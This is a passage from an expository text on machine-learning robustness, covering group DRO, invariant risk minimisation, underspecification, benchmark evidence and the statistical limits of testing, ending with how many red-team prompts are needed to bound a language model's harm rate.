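They tested the method on three datasets, each with a spurious feature. In Waterbirds, which they made by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, waterbirds mostly appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are common in contradictions.

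The first attempt at group DRO mostly failed. Ordinary training classified 94.8% of CelebA test images correctly but only 41.1% in the worst group, and group DRO had the same worst-group accuracy. Both models had fitted every training image almost perfectly, which left hardly any loss in any group, so reweighting the groups had little effect. The errors on rare groups appeared only on the test images.

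Group DRO worked once a penalty on large parameters or early stopping kept the models from fitting the training data so closely. Small groups lose more accuracy between training and test, so the researchers also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of examples in the group and C is a tuned constant. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%. The table shows test accuracy after a search over these settings. "Balanced" means that each training example was equally likely to come from any group.

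| Dataset | Average, ordinary | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary | Worst group, balanced | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 93.5% | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 92.9% | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 81.4% | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11 to 41 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 to 4. Balancing the groups achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but made results worse on MultiNLI, where it seems to have overemphasized a rare group and hurt the others. Sagawa and colleagues also show that when the loss is not convex, there may be no fixed set of weights that leads ordinary training to the DRO solution.

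### Later tests, with and without group labels

Two years later, group DRO's advantage looked smaller in a retest by Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). They used the same three datasets and a fourth, of toxic online comments, and tried 50 random combinations of training settings for each method. Averaged over the four datasets, worst-group accuracy was 73.5% for ordinary training and 80.5% for group DRO. On CelebA, ordinary training reached 79.7%, compared with 47.8% in the earlier experiment.

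An even simpler method, which discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, averaged 78.8%. On CelebA, it trains on about 5,500 images instead of 162,770. Group DRO was clearly ahead only on MultiNLI, with 78.0% against 69.6% for the next best method.

Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. The researchers compared each method's training settings on a validation set, a separate batch of examples, and picked the settings with the highest worst-group accuracy. When they picked by average accuracy instead, which requires no group labels, every method lost between 10 and 24 points.

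That complicates claims about methods that work without group labels. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, assumes that its mistakes come mostly from the groups where the spurious feature misleads, and then trains a second model with those mistakes repeated many times. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculate when this kind of assumption is reasonable. Suppose the spurious feature agrees with the answer in 95% of cases and the first model follows the feature 98% of the time. It then errs on 98% of the minority (5% of cases) and 2% of the majority, so the minority makes up

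0.98 × 0.05 / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) = 72%

of its mistakes. If the first model followed the feature only 90% of the time, the share would be 32%, and most of the repeated examples would come from the majority. In the retest by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice gained only 0.6 points over ordinary training, while balancing the classes, which also needs no group labels in training, gained 2.7. All three still used group labels in validation.

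Garg and colleagues also collect results from earlier papers in which group DRO performs about as well as newer methods. Deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer of a network on a small set of examples with group labels, scored 92.1% on the worst group in Waterbirds and 86.9% in CelebA. Group DRO scored 90.7% and 89.3%. Garg and colleagues' own method uses no group labels and sorts examples into easy and hard branches. The hard branches received 82% of the landbirds on water but only 47% of the benign skin lesions photographed without a patch.

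Some comparisons use group labels even for methods designed to work without them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) chose the final version of every method, including these, by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels to compute. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reports a method that uses no group labels in training or validation and does better than deep feature reweighting on MultiNLI, so group labels may not always be necessary. But the benchmarks have known spurious features, and a developer without group labels can't measure whether the method has worked on a new problem.

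Researchers also apply group DRO to language models, treating sources of training data as the groups. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, study the later stages of training, which mix material such as code, mathematics and safety examples. The source with the worst loss changed on average 41 times per 1,000 steps when the model learned from example answers and 20 times when it learned from rewards. Each step measures the loss only on the source it uses, so the estimates for the others go out of date. Their algorithm therefore adds a bonus to each source's estimated loss, which grows while the source goes unused, and picks the source with the highest total. They report better results on the worst source with little extra computation. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*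 (2026) applies group DRO to training for reasoning. In either setting, a high loss may only mean that a source is inherently hard to predict, in which case extra training on it could be wasted.

### Is the worst case too cautious?

Critics of DRO object that it sacrifices too much in ordinary conditions to prepare for unlikely ones, and this can happen. Suppose the clinic expects an illness rate between 0.5% and 3%. The worst-case cost is 262 for A and 222 for B, so DRO selects B. But B costs only 40 less than A at 3% and 114 more at 0.5%. A clinic that wanted to limit how much it could lose by picking the wrong model would choose A.

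Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, answer the objection by working out what the caution buys. They show that for a small radius ε,

worst-case loss ≈ average loss + g(ε) × S

where S, the sensitivity, measures how quickly the worst case gets worse as the set starts to grow. The factor g(ε) is √ε for smooth f-divergences and ε for the other sets they study. DRO therefore trades average loss against sensitivity, and the radius sets the rate of exchange. What counts as sensitivity depends on the set:

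| Uncertainty set | Sensitivity S |
|---|---|
| Smooth f-divergence | Standard deviation of the losses, times a constant |
| Total variation (a limit on how much weight moves in all) | Half the gap between the largest and smallest loss |
| Weights capped at 1 + ε | Average loss minus the smallest loss |
| Mostly the training data, with a share ε on the worst fraction | CVaR minus the average loss |
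| Wasserstein | Steepest rise in loss per unit of movement |

The capped set is again CVaR with a mild cap. A cap of 1.45 gives the average over the worst 69% of cases, which mainly leaves out the best ones. A decision can therefore score better on this measure by making good outcomes less exceptional, without improving bad outcomes.

Gotoh and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a shop that must order stock before it knows the demand, which is usually low but occasionally very high. Minimising the average cost leads to an order of 24 units. DRO with an f-divergence set increases the order to 44, which reduces the largest losses. DRO with the capped set instead lowers the order to 18, which makes the largest losses worse than with the order of 24. Each order is robust over the set used to choose it. A developer should therefore identify which losses are alarming before choosing a set.

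The shop example also shows that caution can be expensive. With a smaller f-divergence set, sensitivity fell from 211 to 190 (about 10%), while expected profit fell from 13.2 to 10.3 (22%). Gotoh and colleagues agree that this is a lot of profit to lose for that reduction in sensitivity. They recommend plotting average cost against sensitivity for many radii, so that the decision-maker can see the tradeoff before choosing, and changing the situation if every option is poor. For example, if the shop could pay a fair price for the right to return unsold stock, the sensitivity of an order of 44 would fall from 186 to 178 with no change in expected profit. Gotoh and colleagues don't promise that DRO will improve average performance on new data, and they say any gain is likely to be small.

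The formula is exact in the fourth row of the table, but in the other rows it is accurate only for small sets of distributions. It counters the claim that distributionally robust optimization (DRO) is always too cautious. However, a developer who prepares for a large shift needs a large set and has to calculate the worst case directly.

### Choosing the radius

A common way to choose the radius is to make the set large enough that it has, say, a 95% probability of containing the distribution that produced the data. Gotoh and colleagues object that they see no reason to expect a conventional confidence level to give good performance. Another way is cross-validation, in which the developer repeatedly sets aside part of the data and trains on the rest with each candidate radius, then chooses the radius with the lowest average loss on the parts set aside.

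Neither sampling error nor cross-validation on random splits measures distribution shift. For an illness rate of 10%, the sampling error is about 1.9 percentage points either way with 1,000 patients, but only 0.2 points with 100,000. A clinic that used sampling error to set the size of its uncertainty set would prepare for a smaller range of conditions as its records grew, even though flu seasons would be just as severe. The guarantee covers only the error from having a limited sample of the old population. Cross-validation on random splits has the same limitation because every part of the data comes from the same source.

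To prepare for a shift, the developer needs evidence of how much conditions have varied, which labelled data from other years or hospitals can provide. Setting aside a whole year or hospital tests a radius better than a random split does, but the next shift may still be larger than any earlier one.

Combining several imperfect data sources can narrow the set. Şen and colleagues build one uncertainty set for each source and keep only the distributions that lie in all of them. They match the type of set to the fault in the data, such as a total variation set for a known share of outliers or a Wasserstein set for records from a somewhat different population. If the clinic's own records suggested an illness rate between 1% and 20% and regional statistics suggested between 0.5% and 2%, the overlap would be 1% to 2%, and the clinic would switch from B to A. That choice would be wrong if the regional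 figures were out of date, since the guarantee fails when any one of the sets excludes the true distribution. The calculation is also difficult, because earlier exact methods for Wasserstein sets have to consider every combination of records across the sources, or a billion combinations for three sources of 1,000 records each. Şen and colleagues replace these methods with approximations whose size grows only with the total number of records.

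Even with the right radius, the guarantee covers only average loss, so individual patients can still do badly. Group DRO also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same, and a low training loss on a small group doesn't ensure a low loss on new members of that group. In one of the Waterbirds models, accuracy fell from training to test by 15.4 points in the smallest group and by 1.0 point in the largest. The standard objective also uses the same set U for every model, even though a lender's choice of model can change who defaults.

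The radius is hardest to set for changes in P(Y | X), since unlabelled records may not reveal them. A developer who can't wait for new labels has to rely on past shifts or on knowledge of what produces the relation between X and Y.

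## Robustness as reliance on relations that stay stable

A developer who can't say how far conditions will change may still have data collected under several conditions. The developer can instead specify robustness by requiring the model to rely only on relations that hold under all of them, in the hope that these relations will also hold when conditions change again.

### Stable and spurious features

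*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows are photographed in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, so the network can do well by classifying the landscape. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. The landscape is a spurious feature because it predicts the animal in the training data but not in deployment.

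If 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the difference is a sign that the link between animal and background isn't fixed. A developer who shuffles the two collections together, as is common practice, loses that information. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore keep the data in separate environments, such as different places, times or measuring conditions. They call a representation Φ(x), meaning whatever the model extracts from the input, invariant if

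E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in every environment, for each value h that occurs in all of them.

The relation between the full input and the answer may still change.

Invariance has a close connection with causes. In one of their examples, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

X₁ = noise with variance σ²

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The best prediction of Y from both inputs is (X₁ + σ²X₂)/(1 + σ²). In an environment where σ² is 10, the weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91, and where σ² is 20 they are 0.05 and 0.95. If the model uses X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in every environment. A model trained in the ordinary way relies mostly on X₂, and its predictions become useless if something other than Y, such as a broken instrument, starts to determine X₂. Minimising the worst loss over the two environments doesn't help. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, under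 some technical conditions, it amounts to minimising a weighted average of the two losses, and any such average favours X₂.

More generally, they consider all environments that can result from intervening on the inputs while leaving the mechanism that produces Y intact, apart from limited changes in its noise. A predictor is invariant across all these environments exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y, and that predictor also has the lowest worst-case risk over them.

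### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) turns this idea into an objective. It splits the model into a representation Φ and a classifier w that makes predictions from it:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must minimise Rᵉ(w∘Φ) for this Φ in every training environment e

Rᵉ is the risk in environment e. In words, the learner looks for features for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once, and among those it picks the features that predict best. This is hard to solve because each condition contains an optimisation of its own. Arjovsky and colleagues replace the conditions with a penalty:

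min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ]

Here Φ gives the prediction and w is a single number that multiplies it. If scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope of that loss with respect to w isn't zero and Φ incurs a penalty. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for stability.

### The coloured digits

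Arjovsky and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random. They then coloured most images with label 1 red and most with label 0 green. The colour disagreed with the label in 20% of cases in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment. Two simple rules have these accuracies:

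| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go by the digit | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Go by the colour | 80% | 90% | 10% |

The penalty is easy to calculate if labels, digit groups and colours are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is squared error. The best colour rule for the two training environments together predicts 0.7 times the colour, with losses of 0.65 and 0.37, a total of 1.02. The best digit rule predicts 0.5 times the digit group and loses 0.75 in each environment, a total of 1.50, so the colour rule has the lower loss without a penalty. But the best multiplier for colour is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the slopes at 0.7 are 0.14 and −0.14, and their squares add up to 0.039. The best multiplier for the digit group is 0.5 in both, so its penalty is zero. With λ at 100, the colour rule's total rises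 to 4.94 and the digit rule's stays at 1.50.

Neural networks behaved much as this calculation suggests:

| Training | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary, on images without colour | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85% accuracy in training, so the ordinary network had probably also memorised some of the flipped labels. IRM's accuracy was about six points below that of a network given images without colour, even though no one had specified to IRM that colour was the problem.

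### How many environments are enough?

The coloured digits have one unstable feature and two training environments. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses problems with more unstable features. It assumes unlimited data from each environment, so the failures it finds do not come from small samples. If the inputs are a linear mixture of stable and unstable features, IRM finds the stable rule only when there are more environments than unstable features. Otherwise, some rule that uses unstable features meets all of IRM's conditions and has a lower training risk than the stable rule, so IRM selects it.

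For example, suppose two unstable features have equal noise. Among positive cases, they average 2 and 1 in the first training environment and 1 and 2 in the second. Among negative cases, the averages have the opposite signs. The sum of the features looks stable because it averages 3 among positive cases in both environments. But if the features average −2 and −1 among positive cases in deployment, their sum averages −3, and a model that relies on it tends to predict the wrong class. A third training environment with averages of 1 and 1 would have revealed the instability, because the sum would have averaged 2 there.

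The result for non-linear models is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that matches the ideal stable rule on almost all training cases and follows the rule ordinary training would learn on the rest. With 100 unstable features, these exceptions can be as rare as 4 in a million, so they barely change the penalty. In a new environment sufficiently unlike the old ones, nearly every case is an exception, and the model follows the ordinary rule. The developer could prevent this by collecting environments that cover the whole range of possible conditions, but then ordinary training or DRO should work about as well.

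This proves that such a model exists and would score well, but it does not prove that training would find it. Arjovsky and colleagues had reported that two environments were often enough in their experiments, though they said they could not guarantee this for non-linear models. The results on coloured digits support their finding, but only on an artificial problem with a single unstable feature.

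The environments also have to differ in ways that make the unreliable relations vary. The pneumonia records came from 78 hospitals, but if nearly all of them sent asthmatic patients to intensive care, the link between asthma and survival was stable across them, and nothing in the data would have led IRM to drop it. Only data from hospitals that treated those patients differently could have shown that the link was unsafe to rely on.

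### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the researchers behind IRM, soon tested it against its rivals in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They built DomainBed, a common set of tests for domain generalisation, the task of learning from several environments and predicting in an unseen one. They ran nine methods on seven image datasets, tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test environment, and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 neural networks in total.

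Ordinary training averaged 67.0%, IRM 66.0% and group DRO 65.5%. The best method, CORAL, which makes the mean and covariance of the features match across environments, reached 67.2%. However the researchers chose the settings, no method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. On the coloured digits alone, IRM's advantage depended on that choice:

| Data used to choose the settings | Ordinary training | IRM |
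|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Each training environment in turn, left out of training | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The figures are averages over the choice of test environment. The pattern probably arises because a large λ makes the model stop using colour, which lowers its accuracy in the training environments. A developer who chooses λ by that accuracy will pick a value that has little effect. Choosing λ by accuracy in the test environment works, but it requires labelled data from conditions that are supposed to be unknown. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings.

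IRM's defenders can reply that most of these datasets were a poor test of it. If people label a photograph by looking at it, the relation between image and label should be much the same in every environment, and Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well on such problems. They saw more promise for IRM where the label comes from a source other than the image, such as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray. Coloured digits was the only one of the seven datasets in which the environment changed the relation between image and label. The comparison is therefore good evidence that IRM doesn't improve ordinary image recognition, but much weaker evidence about how it performs on medical or financial records, where the relation between inputs and labels often changes.

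### The cost of discarding features

Unstable features carry information, so a model that ignores them is less accurate when conditions stay the same. On the coloured digits, the digit rule is 75% accurate in training conditions, while the colour rule is 85% accurate. If a share s of future cases comes from the reversed environment and the rest from the training environments, the colour rule's accuracy is 85 − 75s per cent, so the digit rule is better only when s is above about 13%. A developer who thinks a reversal is very unlikely has a reason to keep using colour.

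The loss can be larger in medicine, because symptoms and test results are effects of an illness rather than causes. In the clinic example, 37.5% of the patients that model B flags are ill when the illness rate is 10%, but only about 5% are ill when the rate is 1%. IRM trained on one clinic of each kind would treat the flag as unstable, even though the flag's error rates are the same at both. Keeping the flag and adjusting for the illness rate, as one does under label shift, would be better. So the developer still has to decide whether the relation that should be stable is the answer given the features or the features given the answer. Partly for this reason, Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid the word "spurious", which some researchers now apply to any feature that doesn't cause the label, including effects of the label.

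### Underspecification

Sometimes a model can be more robust without being less accurate, because the training data don't determine which model training produces. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the best-scoring model has to use a spurious feature, as with the coloured digits. Models trained the same way should all share the fault in a structural conflict, whereas under underspecification they can behave differently in use because of chance differences in training.

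One example is a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early data determine only that difference. Both β = 0.6 with D = 2 and β = 0.15 with D = 20 give growth of 0.1 a day and fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that, at the peak, 1.5% of the population will be infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second.

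To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained each model many times, changing only details such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. They compared the copies on stress tests, which measure behaviour that the ordinary test doesn't. For image recognition, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, and 30 of BiT, a larger one that had first learned from about 300 million other images. The BiT copies shared that first stage and differed only in the final training. One stress test, ObjectNet, contains images of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

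| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, and a copy's score on ordinary images did little to predict its score on the corrupted ones. Two copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary images and 51% of ObjectNet images. The seed explains only a small part of the failure, though. Pixelation lowered the average copy's score by 56 points, and the copies differed by only two or three points, so choosing the best one would recover little of the loss.

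The differences were larger in language models. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, from scratch five times, and then trained each version 20 more times for each of several tasks. On a task that scores how similar two sentences are, all 100 models did about equally well, and their scores had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores. The researchers also compared how similar each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, to one about a man and to one about a woman. The correlation between the difference in these two ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models. More accurate models did not rely much more on gender than less accurate ones, so a developer could have picked a less stereotyped model with little or no loss of accuracy.

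The medical evidence is thinner. Ten copies of a model for diagnosing eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from their training data, but there were only 287 such photographs. Among ten copies of a skin-disease model, accuracy on one skin type varied more than chance would easily explain, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory. The problem also affects linear models. The researchers built 1,000 that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different choice among nearly interchangeable genetic variants. A model's accuracy on British participants was only weakly correlated with its accuracy on others (rank correlation 0.135).

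### Accuracy on the line

Other experiments suggest that accuracy on ordinary test data is a good guide to accuracy under shift. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and scored each on ordinary and shifted test data. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the two accuracies usually fell along a straight line. The line explained 99.6% of the variation for a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Models generally lost accuracy under shift, but by a predictable amount. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model along the same line.

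Ordinary accuracy did not always predict accuracy on new data. On tissue slides from a hospital not included in training, models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The pattern also failed under some kinds of added image noise. In the census data described earlier, accuracy in California was a poor guide to accuracy in Puerto Rico.

These results are compatible with underspecification. Miller and colleagues compared models that ranged from poor to excellent, and most of the variation in their scores under shift reflected their overall quality. D'Amour and colleagues held the ordinary score almost constant, which left only the differences that score doesn't measure. The linear trend is a good reason to prefer a model with 90% accuracy to one with 70%, but not to choose between two models that differ by a tenth of a point.

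### Do the benchmarks contain the shifts that matter?

A straight line may also mean that the shift was too mild to make reliance on spurious features a disadvantage. On the coloured digits, if colour still agreed with the label in 80% of test cases, the colour rule would score 80% and the digit rule 75%. A benchmark built on that shift would rank the model that uses colour higher, and ordinary accuracy would predict shifted accuracy well. The digit rule would score higher only if agreement fell below 75%.

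*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that the same methods can look fragile or robust depending on which environments are used. In the usual version of the coloured digits, standard methods do well in the two environments where colour agrees with the label and very badly in the one where it mostly disagrees. Adding a fourth environment in which colour agrees somewhat less often left that gap in place, but adding one with a reversed colour relation instead removed most of it.

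*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that models can become less accurate under shift as their ordinary accuracy rises. This can happen when the training labels contain errors that the models memorise and the inputs contain irrelevant features. Making the models larger can strengthen the effect.

More recent work hasn't settled how common such cases are. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes much of the progress reported before DomainBed to inconsistent test procedures. It also cites evidence that the older datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts, and that methods that excel on artificial shifts still lose a lot of accuracy on natural ones. Its own benchmark, for models that combine several kinds of input, widens the range by adding tests with corrupted or missing inputs. But a benchmark alone can't show whether it includes the shift that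 a particular hospital or bank will meet.

### Large pretrained models

Developers now often start from a model that someone else has trained on a very large dataset, which can help a great deal with distribution shift. BiT was about ten points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images but 26 points more accurate on ObjectNet. BiT was also a bigger network, so pretraining may not explain all of the difference. A broad dataset can contain cows on beaches as well as in pastures, which makes the background a less reliable shortcut.

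Pretraining doesn't remove underspecification, however. The BiT copies still differed in stress tests, and with BERT the pretraining seed affected how strongly the finished models relied on gender. Everyone who builds on the same pretrained model may therefore inherit whatever reliance its seed happened to produce. Pretraining also had mixed effects on the line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy. In the experiments by Miller and colleagues, models pretrained on ImageNet followed the same line as the others on satellite images but a different one on wildlife photographs. On the tissue slides, pretraining did not make ordinary accuracy a better guide to shifted accuracy. All of these models date from 2021 or earlier and are far smaller than today's, so the results show that pretraining can leave these problems in place, but not how large the problems are now.

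Pretraining also makes benchmarks harder to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the standard definition of domain generalisation requires an unseen test environment but doesn't mention pretrained weights. If the pretraining data included sketches, a model later trained on photographs that does well on sketches may be relying on what it learned in pretraining. IRM also requires each example to be labelled with its environment, and a developer who downloads a finished model may have no record of its training data.

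## Why testing cannot cover every situation

Whichever method a developer uses to prepare a model for new conditions, someone has to check that it worked, usually by testing. Testing has three limits. There are far more possible situations than anyone can list, rare failures may not appear in any practical number of trials, and for many tasks nobody has a rule for deciding whether an output is a failure. Faster computers can run more trials, but they don't provide that rule.

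### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose 30 yes-or-no conditions could affect how a self-driving car behaves, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a cyclist is nearby. These conditions can combine in 2³⁰ ways, or about 1.07 billion. At one test per second, testing them all would take 34 years, and ten more conditions would raise that to about 35,000 years. The pneumonia models used up to 46 findings. Even if each finding had been a yes or no, there would have been 70 trillion possible combinations, and the study had records of 14,199 patients.

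A tester can instead aim to cover every pair of conditions. Thirty conditions form 435 pairs, and each pair has four settings (both present, neither present, only the first present, or only the second present), which makes 1,740 settings in all. Each test covers 435 of them, one for each pair, so the tester needs very few tests.

Eight tests are enough to cover every combination of presence and absence for any two of the 30 conditions. One test includes all 30, so every pair occurs together there. Each condition also occurs in three of the other seven tests, with a different set of three for each condition. This is possible because there are 35 ways to choose three tests from seven. Because the sets differ, each condition in a pair occurs in at least one test without the other. The two sets include at most six of the seven tests, so at least one test has neither condition.

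For groups of three conditions, the tester can set every condition by tossing a coin. Each test then misses a given setting of three conditions with probability 7/8. There are 32,480 such settings, so 78 tests miss an average of 32,480 × (7/8)⁷⁸, or about 0.97. Since this average is below one, some set of 78 tests must cover every setting. The same argument shows that 202 tests are enough for groups of four.

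| Conditions taken together | Settings to cover | Number of tests that is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 8 |
| 3 | 32,480 | 78 |
| 4 | 438,480 | 202 |
| All 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 1,073,741,824 |

If the car fails whenever it is dark and the road is wet, whatever else is happening, the eight tests will trigger the failure. They may miss a failure that happens only when it is dark, the road is wet and no cyclist is nearby. If a failure requires ten particular settings at once, 78 tests with settings chosen by coin toss have only about a 7% chance of triggering it. Covering every pair or triple of settings therefore guarantees triggering only those failures that depend on at most two or three settings, respectively. Underspecification makes this gap more important, because two models that pass all the same tests can still behave differently on untested combinations.

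Many inputs are also measurements rather than yes-or-no conditions. A tester can divide heart rate into low, normal and high, but a model may behave differently at two points within the same range. Engineers can often test a bridge under an extreme load and infer that it will hold a lighter one. Littlewood and Strigini write in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that this inference doesn't work for software, which tends to fail on specific, unobvious combinations of events rather than under high levels of an identifiable stress.

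Someone also has to choose which conditions to list. If the Pittsburgh researchers had listed "has asthma" and "treated at home", a check of all pairs would have shown that their inpatient records contained no patient with both. But treatment at home was not among the model's inputs, so a list based on those inputs would have left it out.

### How much a clean run proves

Most combinations of conditions hardly ever occur, so a tester may do better to draw cases at random from real use and count the failures. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases. If the trials are independent, the chance that it passes n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty, set this equal to 0.05:

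n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n trials without a failure, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1%. A single failure among n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

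The 95% is how often the method would catch a worse model, not the probability that this model is safe, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

The rule of three requires a very large number of tests when failures must be extremely rare. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers programs that may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion on a ten-hour mission, a typical requirement for controlling an aircraft. A program that just meets this requirement would run for ten billion hours on average before it failed. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.14 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that a program meets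 the requirement, the rule calls for three billion missions without a failure, or 30 billion hours.

The time needed for testing depends on how often a system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a program that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing, but one that receives a single input a month needs only 16 days. They add that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, so few of them could save this much time.

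Testing tends to find the frequent faults early, so as developers fix what they find, each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it helps less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to one experimental program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs after one fix to 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in tests of a command-and-control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

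Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a clean run implies about the future. If someone starts with no particular belief about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it runs for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. To have a 95% chance of lasting through the next period, it must already have run without a failure for 19 times as long as that period.

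A tester with good reason to expect a reliable system can claim more than the test results alone support. But Littlewood and Strigini show that if the goal is a median of a million hours to the next failure and the test lasts only 1,000 hours, the tester essentially has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins. A good record with similar products gives some support for that belief. If a development method has met its target in all n previous projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes in ten projects give a probability of about 92%, which is encouraging but far short of a one-in-a-billion standard.

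Kalra and Paddock estimated in 2016 how many miles of road testing it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. Suppose, for round numbers, that human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does at least as well, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take nearly 14 years. If the company changed the software in the meantime, the earlier miles would be evidence about the old version.

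*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding safety level but recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. Most machine-learning models have much easier reliability targets. For example, a hospital can use a few hundred sepsis alerts to measure what share are false, because false alerts are so common.

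### Clean safety tests of language models

Developers often test language models by red-teaming, in which testers write prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test that finds no harmful answers can be strong or nearly worthless evidence, depending on how rare the harm is. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without giving one. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is therefore large enough to detect such a model. But a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 prompts 59.4% of the time.

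| Harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 29,956 |
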